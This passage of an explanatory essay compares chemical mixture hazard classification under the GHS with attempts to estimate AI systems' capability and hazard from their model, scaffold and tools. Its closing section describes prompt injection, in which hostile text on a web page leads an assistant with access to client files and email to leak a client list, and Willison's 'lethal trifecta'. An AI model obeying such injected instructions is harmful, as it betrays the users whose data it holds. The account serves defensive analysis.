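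Suppliers do not add up the concentrations of different carcinogens when they classify a mixture. Ten Category 1 carcinogens at 0.09% each would not put a product in Category 1, because none reaches the 0.1% limit, but 0.9% of a single one would. It is hard to see a toxicological reason for the difference, although treating one carcinogen as a dilution of another is hard to justify when they cause different cancers.

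The limits apply to the hazardous substance itself, not to the bought-in mixture that contains it. In another of Karjalainen's examples, a supplier makes a product that is 1% bought-in mixture. The mixture carries a cancer label because 1% of it is a carcinogen. The final product contains only 0.01% of the carcinogen, so it doesn't need the label. The supplier could not have worked this out from the mixture's label without knowing the mixture's composition.

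Suppliers cannot rely on any of the cut-offs alone. If a supplier has information that an ingredient is hazardous below the limit, OSHA requires it to classify the mixture accordingly. The supplier needs much stronger evidence to ignore an ingredient above the limit. Its data must be conclusive and must rule out the possibility that the ingredient becomes more hazardous in the mixture. The European Union also sets special limits for individual substances. These must be stricter than the general limits if the data justify this, but can be more lenient only in exceptional cases.

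### How often the formula agrees with animal tests

Pesticide companies have tested many finished products on animals, so researchers can check the formula against those results. *Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared calculated and measured results for 620 agricultural chemicals and 51 antimicrobial cleaning products from eight companies. The calculated and measured GHS categories agreed for 484 of the 671 products, or 72%.

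| Result of the animal test | Products | Same category by formula | Formula too mild | Formula too severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Category 3 | 50 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| Category 4 | 236 | 134 | 85 | 17 |
| Category 5 or unclassified | 381 | 337 | 0 | 44 |

Guessing "Category 5 or unclassified" every time would have been right for 57% of the products, so the formula's 72% agreement rate is only 15 percentage points better. When the formula was wrong, it understated the hazard almost twice as often as it overstated it. It correctly classified only a fifth of the 50 Category 3 products, and it would have left ten of the 50 without a Category 1 to 4 warning.

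The method of comparison may have made the formula look worse than it is. When an animal test gave only a range, such as 300 to 2,000 mg/kg, Hamm and colleagues used the lower end. A value of exactly 300 mg/kg falls in Category 3, so some products in that row may belong in Category 4.

Other studies have reached very different agreement rates. Corvaro, Gehen and colleagues (2016), in *GHS additivity formula*, analysed 225 agricultural products and called the formula a true replacement for animal tests. *Calculating the toxicity of plant protection products* (Settivari, 2019) describes that study as in-house work from DowDuPont's agriculture division. Van Cott and colleagues (2018) concluded that the toxicity of many products is not the sum of their ingredients' toxicity, and that ingredients can make each other more or less harmful. The review *Microbial pesticides* gives the agreement rates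 of the Corvaro and Van Cott studies for oral toxicity, using the four categories of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which have wider limits than the GHS ones.

| Study | Products compared | Share with a lethal dose of 500 mg/kg or less | Agreement on EPA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvaro and colleagues | 199 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Hamm and colleagues | 671 | 18% | 55% |
| Van Cott and colleagues | 210 | 35.5% | 43% |

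The formula agreed with animal tests less often in studies that included more toxic products. Three studies can't prove a trend, but Hamm's data fit this one. The formula agreed with the tests for 87% of products in the mildest EPA category and 26% of those between 50 and 500 mg/kg. Much of the disagreement was also around the EPA's cutoff of 5,000 mg/kg, where a mistake matters little. When Hamm and colleagues merged all products above 500 mg/kg into one group, agreement rose from 55% to 82%.

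The same caution applies to high agreement rates for other routes of exposure. Corvaro and colleagues found 94.3% agreement on the European categories for inhaled products, but 114 of the 123 products were unclassified. Guessing "unclassified" every time would have given 92.7% agreement.

*A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing* (Kurth, Wend and colleagues, 2018), a study by German regulators, examined the products that animal tests had put in a hazard category, since these matter most for safety. It found that the formula underestimated oral and inhalation toxicity for about 45% of them. (CLP is the European Union's version of the GHS.) According to *Microbial pesticides*, the 95 products in the oral comparison were all in Category 4, so the usual mistake was to give no warning where a mild one was due. A related study, *Comparative cytotoxicity of plant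 protection products and their active ingredients* (Adler-Flindt and Martin, 2019), found that the formula was right for 80% of all products but missed 31% of the classified ones.

Choosing only products that did badly in animal tests makes the formula look too mild, since some of them will have done badly by chance. Choosing only the products that animal tests found mildest is also misleading. Settivari recommends the formula as a stand-alone method for showing that a product needs no classification, and Hamm and colleagues call it promising for this. In their data, the formula put 88% of the products that were mildest in animal tests in the mildest group. But a regulator who sees a mild calculated result wants to know how often such results are correct. Of the 432 products the formula put in the mildest group, animal tests put 95 (22%) in a more severe category.

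The calculation tends to err in different directions for skin and eyes. *Microbial pesticides*, citing work by Kurth and colleagues, reports that the weighted sums were right for 69% of 32 skin irritants and too mild for 22%. For 90 products that had damaged or irritated eyes, they were right for 56%, too severe for almost 40% and too mild for only 6%. The heavy weighting seems to make the eye rules cautious, but also to cause many needless warnings.

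Missing data may be a bigger obstacle than wrong results. California's pesticide regulator tried the formula on 51 spray adjuvants, products that help pesticides stick or spread. *A study evaluating the performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation* (2025) reports that the regulator could calculate a result for only 34 of them. Of these results, 82% matched the animal tests on the GHS categories that OSHA uses, 15% were too severe and 3% were too mild. The regulator judged the formula reliable for low-toxicity products if all the active ingredients have known lethal doses and less than 20% of the components are unknown.

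Regulators have drawn different conclusions from such results. In its *Pesticides* guidance, the British regulator HSE wants companies to consider the calculation before they test any product on animals. Under its *Mixtures Equation Pilot Program to Reduce Animal Testing*, the US EPA asks companies to send in calculations alongside the animal test results. The pilot began in 2016 or 2017, and the EPA still listed it in March 2026.

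### Why calculated and measured results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the animal tests, because no formula could agree with them much better than they agree with each other. Coja's *Application of the calculation method in regulatory risk assessment*, from a 2017 workshop, gives an example in which the lethal dose for rats depended on the liquid used to deliver the chemical. It was 31 mg/kg in peanut oil, 200 in vegetable oil and more than 2,000 in a watery suspension, so the results ranged from Category 2 to no category. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) looked at chemicals that laboratories had tested more than once. Different test methods agreed at least 75% of the time on whether the lethal dose was above or below 2,000 mg/kg, and repeats of the same method agreed more than 90% of the time.

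The formula also has no term for the solvent, although a solvent that carries a poison through the gut wall raises the amount that reaches the blood. Settivari points out that the formula treats all ingredients as if they were in the same solvent and did not interact. Kurth and colleagues note in *A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing* that pesticides and the substances mixed with them can each change how the body takes up and processes the other.

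Other errors come from leaving out an ingredient. *Comparative toxicity of plant protection products, their active substances and mixtures* compares the measured toxicity of a whole product with predictions based on its only active substance. In zebrafish embryos, the predicted toxic concentration was 1.2 micromoles per litre, close to the measured 1.0. In human liver cells, the prediction was 74.1 and the measured value was 18.2, so the product was about four times as toxic as predicted, probably because of the other ingredients. In *Environmental risk assessment of biocidal products*, predictions from the active substance alone underestimated one product's toxicity to aquatic organisms, and including a single classified additive in the calculation removed the error. Both results can be explained without an interaction between ingredients.

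At the same workshop as Coja, Korinna Wend of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment presented a case that is harder to explain. The formula gave a pesticide product an ATE of 60,000 mg/kg, which would make it practically harmless, but tests on rats put it in Category 3, with a lethal dose of at most 300 mg/kg. Seven of its eight ingredients had lethal doses recorded only as "more than 2,000" mg/kg, and the eighth, which made up less than 1% of the product, had a lethal dose of 1,091 mg/kg. Even if all seven doses were only just above 2,000, the formula would give about 2,000 mg/kg for the product. So either the ingredients made each other at least six times as toxic or some of the data were unreliable, and Wend concluded the latter.

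### How often chemicals interact

The pesticide company Syngenta states in its brief *Formulation toxicity* that significant departures from additivity are rare. Independent evidence broadly supports this for pairs of pesticides, but less so for some other chemicals. In *Quantifying Synergy*, Cedergreen (2014) reviewed experiments on pairs of chemicals and counted a pair as synergistic if it was at least twice as toxic as addition predicted. The review found synergy in 7% of 194 pesticide pairs, 3% of 21 metal pairs and 26% of 136 pairs of antifouling chemicals, which keep organisms from growing on ships. The difference between predicted and observed toxicity was rarely more than tenfold.

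A factor of two can still change a label. If A and B in the cleaning liquid made each other twice as toxic, its ATE would fall from 385 to about 192 mg/kg, moving it from Category 4 to Category 3. A product that started at 1,500 mg/kg would stay in Category 4. Cedergreen's percentages also describe only pairs that researchers chose to study, and they may prefer pairs they expect to interact. On the other hand, most products have more than two ingredients, which gives more chances for an interaction.

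Interactions can also make a mixture less toxic. Schultz and Dawson, in *Equations for estimating binary mixture toxicity*, tested pairs that all contained the same reactive chemical. Some were slightly more toxic than predicted, others matched the prediction, and some were less toxic, to the point of antagonism.

Schultz and Dawson compared their results with two models. The first adds the doses, as the GHS formula does. The second, independent action, applies when chemicals harm the body in unrelated ways, so that each has its own chance of killing the animal. If a dose of one chemical kills 20% of rats and a dose of another kills 30%, then 56% of rats given both survive (0.8 × 0.7) and 44% die.

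The models' predictions differ most at small doses. Suppose rats get ten chemicals, each at a tenth of the dose that would kill half of them, and none of these small doses would kill any rats on its own. Independent action predicts that no rats die, while dose addition predicts that half of them die, because the ten tenths add up to one full dose.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested this with eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. They used yeast cells altered to respond to oestrogen, and kept each chemical below the level at which it had a detectable effect. Together the eight produced a clear response, about as large as dose addition predicted. The chemicals acted in the same way and their small doses added up, so this was not synergy. The result is good evidence for using addition with similar chemicals, but it provides little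 evidence about chemicals that act differently.

The result matters most when people are exposed to many products at once, which one product's label does not cover. The European Union has debated a "mixture assessment factor" for such exposure. Regulators would divide the safe exposure to each chemical by a fixed number to allow for the others. With a factor of ten, exposure to ten chemicals at their new limits would, under dose addition, be equivalent to exposure to one chemical at its old limit.

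In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission promised to assess how to add such a factor to REACH, the main European law on chemicals. It then postponed the revision of REACH several times and had not published a proposal by the end of 2025. The main argument for a fixed factor is that nobody knows which combinations people are exposed to, so nobody can do the calculation properly. The main argument against it is that a few chemicals often account for most of the combined risk, and a fixed factor would restrict the others just as heavily. The factor would limit exposure but would not change a product's GHS class.

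## Calculating an AI system's capability from its parts

To calculate the office assistant's capability with a formula like the one for chemical mixtures, the firm would need a common unit for the model, the scaffold and the tools, and an amount of each. It would also need some assurance that a part contributes about as much in one system as in another.

AI researchers have mostly tried to calculate capability (how well a system does its tasks) rather than hazard. A capability estimate could still help with some hazard classes, because a system that can't exploit software flaws is not much of a hacking hazard. It would be little help with a hazard such as leaking a client list, since a less capable assistant might leak the list more often.

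### Training compute as a common unit

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt at a common unit. They reviewed improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. The original researchers had used different benchmarks, whose scores can't be compared directly, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

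Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and 55% once it can use a search engine. If a developer could also reach 55% without search by training a model with five times as much compute, search has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that test.

One of their real examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that can use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It did better on tests of facts, maths and dates than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools therefore have a gain of more than 20 on those tests.

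| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
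| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't have much confidence in any single one. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with most of the other tasks that more training would improve.

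Because these gains are multiples, an AI version of the chemical formula would multiply them. If training a model took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and search has a gain of 5 and a scaffold a gain of 3, the complete system should perform like a plain model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(equivalent compute) = log(training compute) + Σ log(gainᵢ)

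The formula has no concentrations, because each part is either present or absent. It works only if the gains are independent, and Davidson and colleagues left open how much several enhancements achieve together. Most of their figures are minimums, so multiplying them can't determine the combined gain.

### Other units since 2023

Later work suggests that the gain from an enhancement isn't fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training compute rather than a single number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a change in model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

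Both works are about training methods, but the 2023 survey had already noted that step-by-step reasoning also usually helps larger models more. If the same is true of tools, the gain from search measured on a small model can't be used for a large one. An acid's ATE, by contrast, is the same in every product. The unit is also difficult to use in practice. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the estimates can't account for differences in training data, and that companies often don't publish the details of their training.

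In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a measure of model capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the results OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster.

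Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Loss leaves out even more of a composite system, because components such as an email tool have no pretraining loss. OpenAI also used text from its own codebase, so a competitor without access to that text can't produce a comparable figure.

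### Predicting how teams of agents perform

Another approach is to test many systems and fit a formula to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, later extended), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT did this for systems with one or more agents. They compared five designs. The success rates and turns below are averages.

| Design | How the agents work together | Success rate | Turns per task |
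|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without checking them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | A lead agent divides up the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 |

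The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in every design on the first four benchmarks. They ran eight on the last two, which they added after Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models. This made 260 configurations in total. Within each benchmark, the instructions, tools and computing budget were meant to be the same for every design.

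On average, a team did about as well as a single agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. In Minecraft, the independent team lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative decrease of 70.0%.

Much of the difference comes from how well the tasks divide among agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks and crafting them. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could see the inventory.

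Kim and colleagues' formula predicts the success rate from these factors:

- the model's score on a general index of intelligence
- the number of tools and the number of agents
- the success rate of a single agent on the same work
- five measures of coordination, such as the number of messages per turn and how much the agents' outputs overlap

The formula also has nine interaction terms, including one that allows for extra agents helping less when a single agent already does well. It has 20 coefficients in total.

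The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicting the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every configuration. The predictions had an R² of 0.373, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The typical error was therefore about √(1 − 0.373), or 79%, of the error from guessing the average. When the researchers measured each model's capability by its average success as a single agent, R² rose to 0.413.

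A version with only four coefficients, based on the model's intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents, did almost as well, with an R² of 0.360. These inputs seem suited to an ingredient method because a supplier could know all three without running the complete system. However, each benchmark had its own number of tools, from 2 to 16, so the formula doesn't show whether more tools raised the success rate or the benchmarks with more tools were easier.

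They found that extra agents rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and this result held up best in their statistical checks. A developer has to test the single agent before using this rule.

### Why a good ranking does not give a category

Kim and colleagues found that their formula picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a formula based only on the model's capability and 20% for picking at random. The formula can do this despite its low R² because it only has to rank the designs correctly.

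Suppose the formula predicts success rates of 40%, 45% and 50% on a hacking test for three designs, and the true rates are 60%, 65% and 70%. A buyer who uses the formula to find the most capable design will choose correctly. But if a hazard category starts at 55%, a classifier who relies on the formula will wrongly leave all three designs out of it.

The error is likely to be larger for a new kind of work. Kim and colleagues had difficulty predicting the actual success rates on each benchmark from the other five. A firm with a new product usually has this problem, since its employees' work won't closely match any of the benchmarks.

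The choice of what to predict can also make a hazard label much more alarming. One of the measures Kim and colleagues used estimates the extra work caused by failures of coordination. By that measure, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. When the researchers counted failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

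A developer with 2,560 possible combinations of model and tools could still save some work by using a formula to rank them by likely hacking capability and testing the top few first. The developer would then assign the category based on the test results.

### Adding up four parts of a coding agent

The simplest test of additivity is to install each part alone, add up the gains, and compare the total with the gain from installing all the parts together. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the figures for a coding agent. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) They started with GPT-5.4 and a scaffold whose only tool was for running commands. Over ten rounds, other AI agents studied the coding agent's failures and rewrote the scaffold, which raised the success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

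Lin and colleagues then tested each of four new parts separately in the original scaffold. The parts were a memory of lessons from earlier tasks, middleware (code that ran between the model's steps and forced a final check), an improved command tool, and a new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
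|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | +5.6 | −37.5 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools alone | +3.3 | −12.5 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware alone | +2.2 | +12.5 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt alone | −2.3 | −12.5 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| **Sum of the four** | **+8.8** | **−50.0** | **+18.1** | **−0.1** |
| **All four together** | **+7.3** | **+12.5** | **+10.0** | **+1.6** |

Across all 89 tasks, the sum is only 1.5 points too high. That is a little more than one task and could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts do not simply add up, but they compare the 7.3 points with 11.1, the sum of the three positive gains. Including the system prompt, which lowered the score, removes most of that gap.

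The results by difficulty give their conclusion more support. On the medium tasks the sum is 8.1 points too high, which is equivalent to between four and five tasks. On the easy tasks it is far too low, though there are only four easy tasks. These errors partly cancel in the total, so the close overall agreement is somewhat lucky.

Some of the gap on the medium tasks arises because no score can exceed 100%. The original scaffold already succeeded on 78.2% of them, and adding the three components' separate gains, 18.1 points in total, gives 96.3%. Independent action, the chemists' alternative to dose addition, avoids this problem by multiplying the failure rates. Memory alone left 75% of the original failures, tools alone left 58% and middleware alone left 83%. If these effects are independent, about 37% of the failures should remain, which gives a success rate of 92%. The measured rate was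 88.2%, so multiplying failure rates instead of adding gains closes about half of the gap.

The rest may be chance or overlap between the parts. According to Lin and colleagues, the memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its finished work, so with all three it wastes turns on repeated checks. They say this is why memory alone did better on the hard tasks (63.3%) than the full scaffold (53.3%). But adding up the parts' separate effects also puts memory alone ahead, because each of the three parts other than memory lowered the score on hard tasks.

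The same scaffold helped by different amounts depending on the model and the task, which is a bigger problem for an ingredient formula. The scaffold raised the success rate by 10.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but by 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 at a higher or lower reasoning setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the gain with GPT-5.4 was 0.4 points.

Some of the original gain may also reflect tuning to the test, because the agents improved the scaffold on the same 89 tasks that Lin and colleagues used to measure it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) raises the related objection that one component of the method can bring in scaffolds other people had already tuned to the benchmark. Its own comparison used the method with that component switched off.

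### Testing every combination of five components

Lin and colleagues report six of the 16 possible combinations of four parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components. One was a set of tools for searching and submitting answers. The other four were written instructions to plan, keep notes, reason in a fixed format and reflect after each step. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on questions that require facts from several articles. Liu scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones.

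The results appear to strongly support additivity. A formula that gives each component a fixed value, whatever else is present, explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores and had an R² of 0.872 on combinations left out of the fitting. Adding a term for every pair of components reduced the held-out R² to 0.748, because 32 results are too few to estimate so many terms. Liu concludes that developers can assess the components independently.

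But almost all of the fit comes from the tools. Systems with tools scored 0.204 on average and those without scored 0.043, partly because the systems without tools had no command for submitting an answer. This difference alone explains 86% of the variation, as calculated from Liu's published scores. Among the 16 combinations that include tools, adding up fixed values for the other four components explains only about 37% of the variation. Much of the rest may be due to chance, since the system with tools alone scored 0.284 in this run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs.

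Some components seemed to help in some combinations and hurt in others. Adding the fixed reasoning format to a system that had only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to a system that had tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. No single reversal was statistically significant after Liu corrected for the number of comparisons.

The best combination also depended on the task. On the article questions, the model scored highest with tools alone. On school maths problems, it got 22% right with tools alone, 33% with tools and reflection, and 43% with the reasoning format as well. Adding planning and notes to those three lowered its score to 24%.

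With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, every combination Liu tried on the article questions scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu suggests that unnecessary components do less harm to more capable models. That may be true of short questions, but Liu's systems could take only four steps. In Starace's tests on longer tasks, the scaffold still made a large difference to some of the strongest models.

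Two other studies show that it is hard to give a component a fixed value, even when it is paired with the same other component. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) found that memory helped modestly in simulated science tasks and was most useful together with self-reflection. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) found that adding memory to reflection lowered performance on database questions. With five attempts at each of 51 questions, the system solved 58.8% using reflection alone and 52.9% using both, a difference of three questions.

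The cause in the database study was a conflict between the two components. The memory recorded the name of the right table, so the system did not need to list all the tables again. But the reflection component had written a plan that began with listing them, and the system usually followed it. The system skipped this step 77% of the time with memory alone, but only 20% of the time with both components.

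### Legal limits based on training compute

The chemical rules let suppliers ignore most ingredients below a cut-off value. European law has cut-offs for AI models too, but they are based on training compute. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the limit. The presumption doesn't depend on the tools a model can access, but the Commission can consider them when it designates a model, along with the model's benchmark results and number of users.

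Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. If the original poses systemic risk and the firm can't find out how much compute it took, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

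Regulators have good reasons for basing limits on training compute. It reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data, and the provider can estimate it without running benchmarks. Developers also plan their computing needs in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will pass the limit. The Commission accepts that compute is only a rough guide to capability. A high limit for modifications also keeps thousands of small firms from taking on a provider's duties just because they adapted a model to their own documents.

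The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a modification can greatly increase capability while using little compute. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for an enhancement typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer's used about 0.1%, less than one three-hundredth of the limit, yet on some tests its tools improved performance as much as a more than twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

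A new scaffold may need no training. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a small Gemma model that can run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 out of 1 on practical tasks in their own scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. The one-third rule would count the change of scaffold as zero. Chemical regulators lower the cut-off for potent ingredients, such as insecticides with a high M-factor, but the one-third rule has no such adjustment.

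The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the rule decides who has a provider's duties, not how hazardous the model is. Under the EU's code of practice, the original provider should already test its model with the tools and scaffolds it expects customers to use. The enhancements from 2023 would probably also add less today, since many current models learn to use tools and reason step by step during training.

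Another problem with the 10²⁵ limit is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes improvements in later training, is a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations.

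| Fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times a year | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 times a year | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could soon build a model well below the limit that matches an earlier one above it. Toxicity limits don't become outdated this way, because finding a cheaper way to make a poison doesn't change its lethal dose.

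Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. Kaplan reports that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. MIRI relied on such estimates for earlier models, so its range of 16 to 60 is uncertain.

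Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute limit can therefore identify many of the developers who should test thoroughly, provided the Commission uses its power to change the limit. A compute limit is much less suitable as the boundary of a hazard category.

### What could stand in for concentration

An ingredient formula also needs an amount for each part. Software size is not a good measure of that amount. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents, one of which has a scaffold of about 100 lines. That agent's reported scores on software repairs are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the models and test dates differed.

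The number of tool calls is closer to a chemical dose. If the assistant calls tool *i* an average of *nᵢ* times per task, and each call has a probability *pᵢ* of causing harm, then:

expected harmful calls per task = Σ(nᵢ × pᵢ)

For example, if the assistant sends three emails per task and one email in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, the email tool contributes 3 in 10,000 per task. The terms resemble those in the chemical formula, with calls per task replacing concentration and the probability of harm per call replacing 1/ATE. The number of calls per task is also a property of the system, while the number of tasks per day is part of exposure.

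Neither number is a property of the tool alone. In Starace's tests, one scaffold made more than three times as many calls as another on the same tasks. The probability of harm depends on what the model has read, so a hostile web page could raise the chance of a bad email from one in 10,000 to one in two. To measure either number, the firm would have to run the complete assistant, which would already be a whole-system test. The formula also gives a misdirected lunch invitation the same weight as a leaked client list.

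Compute at the time of use is easier to measure, and it sometimes increases capability a lot. In the 2023 survey, generating 100 answers and picking the best cost 200 times as much per question, but improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would. But more work doesn't reliably make a system more capable. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the hybrid team took six times as many turns as the single agent and succeeded slightly less often. When they varied the number of agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse. A sum can't represent an ingredient that improves performance up to a point and then reduces it. A label stating how much compute the supplier allowed in its tests would be more useful, because a buyer who allows ten times as much would know that the result may not apply.

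Permissions are the most practical substitute, because the firm can read them from the settings before anyone uses the assistant. They include how many files the assistant can open, whom it can email and how much money it can spend. As long as the software enforces them, they limit the harm however the model behaves, but they don't predict how likely that harm is.

But permissions don't add up the way concentrations do. Access to twice as many files doesn't make a leak twice as likely, and access to private files can lead to a leak only if the assistant can also send data out. Permissions would work better as triggers for a classification, like the cut-off for a carcinogen. A scheme could set a minimum hazard category for any system that can read confidential files and email strangers without approval, however rarely it does so.

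A limit on each call caps the assistant's total reach only if the number of calls is also limited. If the assistant can email ten people at a time but can send any number of emails, it can still reach everyone. If the software also allows only five emails per task, the assistant can reach at most 50 people per task, whichever model the firm installs. The firm could calculate that figure from the parts alone, but it would need to test the complete assistant to find out how often those emails go wrong.

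## Finding hazards that arise only from the combination

Limiting an assistant's permissions can cap the harm it does, but it doesn't show which parts are dangerous together. The GHS has a short rule for ingredients that change each other's effects. OSHA's American version requires anyone classifying a mixture to consider all available information about possible synergy, in which the combined effect is larger than additivity predicts. They may use antagonism, in which the combined effect is smaller, to move the mixture to a milder category only if sufficient data support the change.

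Suppose the formula puts a cleaning liquid in Category 4. If a published experiment suggests that two of its ingredients make each other more toxic, the supplier has to consider a more severe category, but if it suggests that they make each other less toxic, the supplier needs good data before using a milder one. OSHA requires no tests, so if nobody has studied the two ingredients together, the supplier has no evidence of an interaction to consider.

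This is a poor default for AI systems, because developers connect a model to tools in order to change what it can do. It may be tolerable for pesticides, where large interactions are uncommon.

### Mixing and reacting

Unlike synergy, which makes an existing hazard worse, a reaction can create a new one. Bleach and acidic toilet cleaner can each damage skin and eyes, but when mixed they release chlorine, a poisonous gas that neither product contained. The mixture rules don't cover ingredients that react, so they can't be used to predict this hazard.

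The warning appears instead in the safety data sheet, which suppliers give to professional customers. Section 10 of the standard sheet covers stability and reactivity, and lists incompatible materials. The sheet for bleach lists acids there because mixing the two produces a poisonous gas, although the supplier doesn't classify the bleach itself as one.

An AI system resembles a mixture in that the firm can disconnect the email tool and have the original model back, whereas chlorine and salt water can't easily be turned back into bleach. But the system's effects can be more like those of a reaction. In the office assistant, a web browser, a folder of client files and an email account are each fairly harmless alone. When all three are connected, a stranger may be able to obtain the client list by writing a web page, a hazard that would be missed by adding up the hazards of the separate parts.

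Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call AI safety "an emergent property of the deployment stack", meaning it depends on how the model, the other software and the organisation work together. They offer this as a perspective, not an experimental result. If they are right, the list of incompatible materials may be more useful to AI than the additivity formula. Chemists can keep such lists short because they know which groups of chemicals react. A data sheet can therefore name "acids" instead of thousands of products. An AI list would need similar groups, and security researchers have proposed some.

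### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The best-known proposal comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines these properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
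- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The employee's request and a stranger's web page end up in the same input, and models can't reliably identify which instructions have authority. The firm can't be sure in advance whether a model will ignore the hostile ones.

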